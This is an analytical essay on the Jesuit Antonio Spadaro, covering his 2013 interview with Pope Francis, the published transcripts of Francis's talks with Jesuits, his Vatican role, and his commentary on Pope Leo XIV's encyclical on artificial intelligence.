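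Francis was much more concrete about what he wanted from Jesuit thinkers. In June he had told the staff of *La Civiltà Cattolica*, a college of writers who shared a house in Rome, not to "tame the frontiers", and Spadaro asked what he had meant. Francis told him that he had once had a lung disease, for which a doctor prescribed penicillin and streptomycin. The nun on duty tripled the doses because she spent all day with the sick and knew what to do, and he believed that she had saved his life. The doctor was good, Francis said, but he lived in his laboratory, while the nun lived on the frontier. He said that someone who wants to understand drugs in a slum should likewise go and live there rather than hold a meeting about it.

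Spadaro's own interests shaped some of the exchanges. He told Francis about BombaCarta, which he had started while teaching at the Istituto Massimo, a school in Rome. Francis responded by describing how he had taught literature in Santa Fe, Argentina, at 28. His pupils disliked the medieval epic *El Cid* and wanted to read Federico García Lorca, so he set the epic as homework and taught the authors they liked in class. Later he sent two of their stories to Jorge Luis Borges, who liked them and wrote the introduction to a collection.

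In another question, which resembled the argument of *Cybertheology*, Spadaro suggested that people now understand themselves through different categories than in the past. Francis fetched his prayer book and read out a passage by St Vincent of Lérins, a fifth-century monk, on how doctrine grows and deepens with age. He cited slavery and the death penalty as things that people had once accepted without problem. He said that some Church rules had lost their value or meaning, and that it was wrong to treat the Church's teaching as "a monolith to defend without nuance".

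### Did he blur the Church's teaching?

The New York Times first ran its story under a headline about a Church that should be a "home for all". About three hours later it changed the headline to *Pope Says Church Is 'Obsessed' With Gays, Abortion and Birth Control* (2013). Francis had used the word about something slightly different, saying that the Church's ministry cannot be obsessed with passing on "a disjointed multitude of doctrines". The newspaper applied it to the three issues he had named just before. *Pope Francis and His Critics*, a conservative American response in Crisis Magazine, objected that he had said "nothing of the sort". That overstates the difference, because both remarks belong to one argument and he did say there was no need to talk about these issues all the time. Winfield's Associated Press report, *Pope criticizes church emphasis on abortion, gays*, also misapplied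 "obsessed" but correctly described the change as one of tone.

Germain Grisez, an American moral theologian who had advised the Vatican and the American bishops, made the most serious objection. In a letter that the National Catholic Reporter quoted, he said Francis had not considered what would happen when he shared his thoughts so freely in a world eager for help in subverting Catholic truth. He called the pope self-indulgent and compared him to a man unburdening himself to friends "after a good dinner and plenty of wine".

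This is wrong about how the interview came about, because Francis had three meetings and a chance to correct the text. But those facts also make Grisez's worry about consequences harder to dismiss, since the pope could have changed a risky sentence but left it in. Some people did understand the interview in the way Grisez feared. *Pope Francis Shakes Up the Church*, in the National Catholic Register, reported that activists opposed to Church teaching were celebrating a break with earlier popes.

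Defenders replied that Francis had changed the Church's priorities but not its doctrine. Donohue, who led the Catholic League, a conservative American pressure group, pointed out that the pope had not told anyone to stop discussing abortion or homosexuality. Commonweal's editors thought that anti-abortion campaigners who felt rebuked had misread him, and that his view of how to preach the Gospel mattered more. The theologian Stephen Pope, quoted in Marty's *Pope Broadens Agenda to Include, Shock, the Gospel* (2013), expected bishops to see the interview as broadening their agenda.

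The defenders were right that Francis was not changing doctrine on abortion, marriage and contraception, because he said in the same passage that the teaching was clear. Critics looking for doctrinal change had stronger evidence in his comments on St Vincent. There he said that the Church's understanding of the truth grows, and used the death penalty as an example. In 2018 he changed the Catechism to call the death penalty inadmissible.

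In his introduction to a later collection of his interviews, *Adesso fate le vostre domande* ("Now Ask Your Questions", Rizzoli, 2017), Francis wrote that he was still afraid of being misunderstood but wanted to run what he called a pastoral risk. He also wrote that he felt very free when talking with Jesuits. By then Spadaro had found a way to publish those talks as well.

### From a private talk to print

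Spadaro accompanied Francis on more than 45 journeys, according to Santa Clara University. Francis made 47 foreign trips, so Spadaro missed very few unless the university's count includes visits within Italy. On many of these journeys Francis met privately with local Jesuits. In September 2021, he told a group in Bratislava, Slovakia, that the meetings were Spadaro's idea and joked that they gave Spadaro "material for La Civiltà Cattolica".

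Francis usually took questions instead of giving a talk. Spadaro recorded and transcribed the conversation for him, according to Jesuits.eu's *Pope Francis*, and Francis then had to approve the text. In a note to *Conversations with Jesuits in Chile and Peru*, Spadaro wrote that the pope had approved that transcript "in this form". The journal published the text after the trip, subject to its usual review by the Secretariat of State, and other news outlets took it from the journal. Vatican News, the Holy See's news service, treated the published text as authoritative, and Mayaki (2021) called the Bratislava text the "official transcript".

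La Civiltà Cattolica (2021) published that transcript nine days after the meeting, and it made news around the world. Francis had undergone surgery in July. When one of the 53 Jesuits asked how he was, he replied, "Still alive, even though some people wanted me to die." He said he knew that some prelates had held meetings because they thought he was sicker than officially reported, and that they were preparing to elect his successor. Later he complained that a large Catholic television channel continually spoke ill of him. He did not name it, but America (2021) identified it as EWTN, an American network. Three Vatican officials had told the magazine that Francis made the same complaint to EWTN's crew on a flight to Baghdad that March.

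No outside press attended the meeting, but Francis reminded everyone at the start that the journal always published these conversations, so his comment about people wanting him dead was closer to a public statement than to a leak. The format made him candid, but it also left his claims unexamined. A reporter would have asked which prelates he meant and how he knew. Instead, a Jesuit who had worked at Vatican Radio for almost 15 years asked the next question, which was what Jesuits should keep in mind in their pastoral work.

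Later transcripts also caused arguments. Speaking to Jesuits in Lisbon in August 2023, Francis criticised Catholics who replace doctrine with ideology, which led to headlines about "reactionary" Americans. Catholic World Report's *Who is really trying to replace doctrine with ideology?* (2023) mocked the headlines but made the same charge against the pope.

### The books

Spadaro turned much of this work into books. The 2013 interview appeared in Italian as *La mia porta è sempre aperta* ("My Door Is Always Open"). He edited Italian editions of Bergoglio's writings as a Jesuit and archbishop, which let Italian readers compare the new pope with his past. He also ran two international projects in which Francis talked with children (2016) and old people (2018), and the second inspired a Netflix series.

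*Sii tenero, sii coraggioso* ("Be Tender, Be Courageous"), published in 2024, collects eighteen of Francis's conversations with Jesuits. Its title comes from a meeting in the Democratic Republic of Congo. The Vatican press office's English notice dates the meeting to February 2022, but Francis did not visit the country until 2023.

### "The pope's mouthpiece"

When Spadaro left the journal, Catholic News Agency wrote that people knew him as "the pope's mouthpiece" because he defended Francis so often and so outspokenly. In the 2013 interview he had described a humbler role, thanking Francis on behalf of all the editors and writing that even taking notes felt like trying "to suppress a surging spring of dialogue".

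He was being too modest, since he chose what to ask next, reduced six hours of talk to an article, and later thought up the meetings that produced the transcripts. Still, "mouthpiece" is a reasonable word for his part in publishing Francis's approved words. It does not suit what he wrote in his own name, such as the 2017 article or his tweets, because nothing shows that Francis asked for them, and defending someone is different from speaking for him. America reported that Francis thanked the journal for "a faithful interpretation" of his papacy, which implies that the journal was interpreting him and could make mistakes.

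Spadaro came closest to being a spokesman in April 2022, when he summarised for Vatican News a conversation Francis had held with Jesuits in Malta. Capelli (2022), in *Fr Spadaro*, reported that the pope wanted a Church open to great challenges. Until the transcript came out, the public had only Spadaro's account of what Francis had said.

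## What does Spadaro do at the Vatican, and what does he say about artificial intelligence?

On 14 September 2023 the Holy See Press Office (2023) announced that Francis had named Spadaro undersecretary of the Dicastery for Culture and Education, starting on 1 January 2024. He had already been one of the dicastery's consultors, outside experts who advise it. He still held the post of undersecretary in late November 2026. A widely used online encyclopedia still incorrectly lists him as editor of *La Civiltà Cattolica* and as the dicastery's incoming secretary, a rank above undersecretary.

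### An undersecretary's job

Francis created the dicastery in June 2022 by merging two older bodies, one for culture and one for Catholic education. Its culture section deals with the Church's artistic heritage and its relations with artists, scientists and non-believers. Its education section oversees Catholic schools and universities. The prefect is José Tolentino de Mendonça, a Portuguese cardinal and poet.

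The Catholic news site Aleteia (2023) called Spadaro the dicastery's "number three", which is accurate only as a description of his rank. Two secretaries ranked between him and the prefect, and he was due to share the third rank with another undersecretary, Antonella Sciarrone Alibrandi. Under Francis's 2022 constitution for the Vatican's departments, undersecretaries help the secretary, who helps the prefect manage the department's business and staff. Spadaro therefore helps prepare the dicastery's work, but the prefect directs and represents the dicastery. The articles and lectures Spadaro publishes under his own name do not commit the dicastery to his views.

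He also had a vote at both sessions of the Synod on Synodality, in October 2023 and October 2024. Francis had called this worldwide assembly, made up mostly of bishops, to discuss how the Church makes decisions and who takes part in them. Members voted on the final texts paragraph by paragraph, but the Vatican published only the totals, so outsiders cannot tell how he voted. Between the sessions Francis set up ten study groups. Spadaro, who had argued for more than a decade that people live in the internet as well as use it, joined the eight-member group on the Church's mission in the digital environment.

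His conversations with Martin Scorsese are an example of his cultural work. Scorsese, an American film director who grew up Catholic in New York, made *Silence* (2016), about Jesuit missionaries in seventeenth-century Japan whom the authorities press to renounce their faith. Spadaro began interviewing him that year, and in 2024 they published their talks as *Dialoghi sulla fede* ("Dialogues on Faith"). Spadaro had approached the novelist Tondelli in much the same way, though he couldn't interview him. Because the talks with Scorsese began long before Spadaro joined the dicastery, they reflect what he brought to the job more than what it requires of him.

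### Two Vatican documents on AI

In January 2025 Spadaro's dicastery and the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith jointly issued *Antiqua et nova*, a 117-paragraph note on artificial and human intelligence. Pope Leo XIV, elected after Francis died that April, took up the subject in his first encyclical, or formal teaching letter, *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity"). He signed it on 15 May 2026, exactly 135 years after *Rerum novarum*, in which Leo XIII defended the rights of industrial workers. Catholics usually date their social teaching, a body of principles on work, property and politics, from that earlier letter.

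Spadaro's position is not evidence that he drafted either text. In his interviews about the encyclical, he did not claim to have helped write it, and he described how it was written only in general terms, as a long process involving the pope, the dicasteries, theologians, jurists, scientists and AI engineers.

He has, however, explained it often. He first discussed it in an interview with the editor of the magazine *Le Grand Continent*, dated 25 May (Gressani, 2026), which he posted in Italian as *Dialogo a caldo sull’Enciclica "Magnifica Humanitas"*. He said that *Antiqua et nova* had laid the ethical groundwork by distinguishing human from artificial intelligence. In his view, Leo went further by connecting AI with war, work, education and slavery, and by criticising the concentration of power in private companies that operate across borders. Spadaro called the encyclical "more political,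 more geopolitical, more conflictual" than *Antiqua et nova*.

Some of what Spadaro considers new in it comes from applying old principles to new holders of power. One is subsidiarity, the principle in Catholic social teaching that a higher authority should not take over what people or smaller groups can do for themselves. That authority was traditionally the state. In Spadaro's reading, Leo applies the principle to the big technology platforms because they now set the conditions on which people take part in public life. Leo also extends the teaching that the goods of the earth are for everyone, so that it covers patents, algorithms and data.

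The day after signing the encyclical, Leo approved a commission on AI that brings together seven Vatican bodies, which take turns coordinating it for a year. Spadaro told Gressani that it would also govern the Vatican's own use of AI. He later described it as a network rather than a pyramid, and said its form mirrors the technology. The comparison is doubtful because, by Spadaro's own account, Leo objects to a few companies controlling AI, which makes the industry look more like a pyramid.

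### Humans as machines

The second interview, *To Dwell in Possibility* (Jacobson, 2026), appeared in the magazine *Equator* on 9 June. In it, Spadaro said people had missed the encyclical's subject, which is what it means to be human. He summed this up by saying the danger is that "humans will reduce themselves to machines", not that machines will become human.

That sentence is Spadaro's summary, and the nearest idea he cited from Leo is the "Babel syndrome", the habit of translating everything, even the mystery of a person, into data and profit. Leo took the name from the biblical story of the Tower of Babel, whose builders spoke one language. He contrasted that story with Nehemiah's, in which each household in ruined Jerusalem rebuilt its own stretch of the city wall. Spadaro concluded from the two stories that the question is how to distribute the power that technology creates, not whether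 to accept technology.

The danger is easier to see in an example Spadaro used in a later lecture, which Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Daniel Huttenlocher had raised in the *Wall Street Journal* in 2021. They asked whether an old woman's family could visit her less often if a machine in her care home could keep her company, remind her to take her pills and call for help when she fell. Even if the machine were nothing like a person, something could go wrong if her relatives decided that their visits were only for company, reminders and emergency calls.

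Spadaro's sentence leaves out a good deal of the encyclical, though. He also reported that Leo condemns weapons that select their victims without human control, and the badly paid work of people who label data for AI systems. Those harms would remain even if nobody thought of himself as a machine.

Spadaro also came to the encyclical with this reading in mind. In *La Repubblica* on 7 May 2025, the day before Leo's election, Spadaro (2025) wrote that the protection of the human was at stake for faith, as well as the defence of doctrine. He cited Francis, who had told the G7 leaders that to speak of technology is to speak of what it means to be human. A year later he told Gressani he was glad events had not contradicted his forecast that AI would be the next pope's great challenge. He may well be right about Leo, but he was always likely to find this theme in the encyclical.

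### Three misreadings

Spadaro told Jacobson that people misread *Magnifica Humanitas* in three ways. Some take it for a manual of technological ethics and overlook its criticism of a rich and powerful few. Others treat it as a political pamphlet and miss its ethical questions. The crudest error, he said, is to think Leo is hostile to technology, even though Leo wrote explicitly that technology is not "inherently evil".

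The last point is easy to accept, since Spadaro could quote Leo directly. He also told Gressani that Leo describes human innovation as, in a way, sharing in God's act of creation. It is harder to see how Spadaro himself avoids the political misreading. Leo does not name Donald Trump, but when Jacobson asked whether the encyclical was a rebuke to Trumpism, Spadaro said the reference was "transparent" in passages about the culture of power and the normalisation of war. He then described a "new Americanism" that fuses God, country and market into a civil religion. The label is his, adapted from Leo XIII's 1899 letter against American Catholics who fitted doctrine to the values around them.

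With Gressani he brought back another of his own phrases, the "ecumenism of hate" from his disputed 2017 article. He said that AI is a perfect multiplier for the alliance he had described there, because algorithms reward conflict and fake videos make it harder to tell true from false. He warned of an "algorithmic fundamentalism" in which hatred no longer needs preachers. Leo writes about disinformation and religious extremism, but the link to conservative American Christians is Spadaro's own. He offered no evidence for the alliance beyond what he gave in 2017.

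Spadaro was more convincing when Jacobson asked about J. R. R. Tolkien. Leo quotes Tolkien's wizard Gandalf on doing what one can in one's own time without mastering "all the tides of the world". Peter Thiel, an American technology investor, named his company Palantir after the seeing-stones in *The Lord of the Rings*. Spadaro argued that Thiel reads the novel as an epic of power, although its heroes are the smallest people in it and their task is to destroy a ring that nobody can use for good. He added that a palantír shows true images but still leads anyone who thinks he commands it to despair, and he called it perhaps the most exact metaphor for surveillance technology. Leo chose the quotation, but the criticism of Thiel is Spadaro's own interpretation, which is persuasive as literary criticism.

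### "Disarming" AI

Leo's most unusual demand is to "disarm" AI. He means freeing it from a mentality of armed competition, which he thinks has spread from the military into the economy and people's minds. Spadaro told Jacobson he admired the word because it moves the conversation from ethics to geopolitics.

In war, Leo's principle means that a person must make any decision to kill, so that someone can answer for it. Spadaro said that weapons that can act on their own make war easier to wage and harder to control, and that AI can only make war faster, more opaque and more impersonal. Defenders of such weapons argue that accurate machines might kill fewer bystanders than frightened soldiers do. Spadaro did not discuss that argument, but Leo's principle doesn't depend on whether they are right, because it concerns who is responsible and not only how many die.

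For the economy, disarming AI means denying that technical power gives anyone a right to govern. Leo objects to companies that extract health data, epidemiological profiles and genetic maps, often from poorer countries, and he calls this data the new "rare earths" of power. Spadaro called the passage on this "digital colonialism" perhaps the most courageous in the encyclical. When Jacobson asked whether governments were ready to hear such language, Spadaro said he did not know and pointed out that the Holy See has no armies or sanctions.

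The mental side of disarmament is much vaguer. Spadaro called it a war for attention and imagination, without elaborating. A government could require a human to authorise every lethal strike, and inspectors could try to check compliance, but the equivalent rule for attention is not obvious. The most practical suggestions he gave Gressani were age limits on children's access to digital devices, legal duties for service providers, and teaching people to "fast" from AI.

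### His criticism of the encyclical

Spadaro made one criticism of Leo's encyclical, telling Jacobson that it sometimes treats the technology sector in "slightly too monolithic terms", since some people in Silicon Valley work on AI safety for reasons like the pope's. He added that those who pursue profit without restraint greatly outnumber them. The criticism is mild, but Vatican officials seldom publicly criticize a new encyclical, and the view is clearly his own.

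It also helps explain why Spadaro was so pleased that Christopher Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, spoke at the encyclical's launch. He told Gressani that inviting an AI engineer, rather than just any business leader, showed that the Church speaks with Silicon Valley's more reflective figures rather than against Silicon Valley. He noted that Leo had made a special appeal to AI developers.

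*Il Papa e il miliardario ateo*, an article in the Italian Catholic newspaper La Nuova Bussola Quotidiana, took the opposite view of the launch. It granted that Olah had spoken with proper caution, but asked where dialogue ended and marketing began. It compared the event to Leo XIII presenting *Rerum novarum* beside the industrialists of his day, and said the Vatican had risked giving Anthropic an advantage over its competitors.

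The objection has some force against Spadaro's description of Olah, who is an engineer but also helped found a company that sells AI. If the encyclical's main political complaint is that private companies have too much power, a co-founder's thoughtfulness is not enough to justify giving one of those companies a place on the platform. Still, Leo could hardly appeal to developers and then refuse to appear with any. Inviting several companies, or a data labeller as well, would have addressed most of the newspaper's concern.

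### Something people live in, and something people grow

Spadaro gave his most careful account of the technology itself in *Magnifica e ferita* (2026) ("Magnificent and Wounded"), a lecture for Rome's Sapienza University and the diocese of Rieti, and posted his notes on 19 November. He began with Greccio, a village near Rieti where Francis of Assisi set up a manger with hay, an ox and an ass in 1223 to see the poverty of Christ's birth with his own eyes. Spadaro sees this scene as the key to an encyclical that is about algorithms but culminates in God taking flesh.

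He then took up Leo's claim that technology is not neutral. Every device carries choices about what to measure, what to ignore and how to classify people, so its value does not depend only on how people use it. Leo also writes that AI is already the environment in which people are immersed. Spadaro concluded that people now inhabit AI more than they use it, and he called this conclusion decisive. People can put down a hammer, he said, but they breathe an environment and are inside it even when they don't want to be. In his view, the internet had already changed from a means of communication into a place to live, and generative AI goes further because language itself now passes through the machine.

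Leo also writes that modern AI systems are more "cultivated" than "built". Developers choose a design and the material a system learns from, and a training process then adjusts a huge number of values inside it until its answers improve. No one sets those values by hand, and Leo observes that even the designers know little about how the systems work.

Spadaro added that philosophers since Aristotle have distinguished what grows by itself from what someone makes. The looms and locomotives of Leo XIII's time were plainly made, and a mechanic could take them apart. A neural network is not alive, but its makers prepare the conditions and wait for a result they did not design. He compared them to a sower, who is responsible for what he sows even though he does not control what comes up. If he had left out the sower's responsibility, the comparison would have given companies an excuse, because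 people don't blame a farmer for what he can't control.

He asked his audience to remember the image when they came to government, because looking after something that grows is different from certifying a product. That inference is his own, and he draws the contrast a little too sharply. Regulators can certify a product without fully understanding how it works. They approve medicines that nobody fully understands by testing them on patients, and they keep watching for side effects after doctors begin prescribing them. Spadaro's image is a much better argument against relying on a single inspection before release, because a system that its makers did not design in detail may behave in ways that no inspector thought to test.

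### What changed after 2012

Spadaro's 2026 remarks about an environment continue an earlier argument. He was already asking how to live in the time of the Net when he was developing cybertheology. His view of who holds power in that environment has changed much more.

In the 2012 interview published by the Berkley Center, he said that free will governs people's relationship with the Net and that the Net has no central power or mediator. He thought the only real borders left online were language and censorship, and he was encouraged to see people building a "collective intelligence" across countries and faiths. He worried that the state might censor its citizens, but he mentioned Google, Twitter and Facebook without describing them as having power over their users. In 2026 his account of the encyclical centred on such companies, as the owners of the data and the gatekeepers of public life.

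He still believes in free will. In Rieti he said that people can inhabit the new environment as sleepwalkers or awake, as consumers or as guardians. But his advice in 2012 assumed that people could always leave the Net, while in 2026 he thought that even desire passes through the machine, which makes it harder to say how freely anyone chooses. The technology had also changed, from websites and social networks to systems that write and converse, so some of what he said in 2012 may have been right at the time, even though he now describes it differently.

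His change of mood shows most clearly in how he used a remark by Pope Paul VI in 2012 and again in 2026. In 1964, addressing a Jesuit automation centre in Gallarate, northern Italy, Paul spoke of the mechanical brain coming to the aid of the spiritual brain. In 2012 Spadaro called this a great paradigm for approaching technology and ended the interview with it. In 2026 he still found Paul's words extraordinary, but told both Gressani and Jacobson that people now fear the opposite, that the logic of the machine will enter the spiritual brain.

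This new fear brings Spadaro closer to the view of Robert Verrill, the Dominican who doubted in 2016 that the logic of the Web was any good for theology. Anyone extending cybertheology to AI would now have to explain which parts of the machine's logic a theologian should reject.
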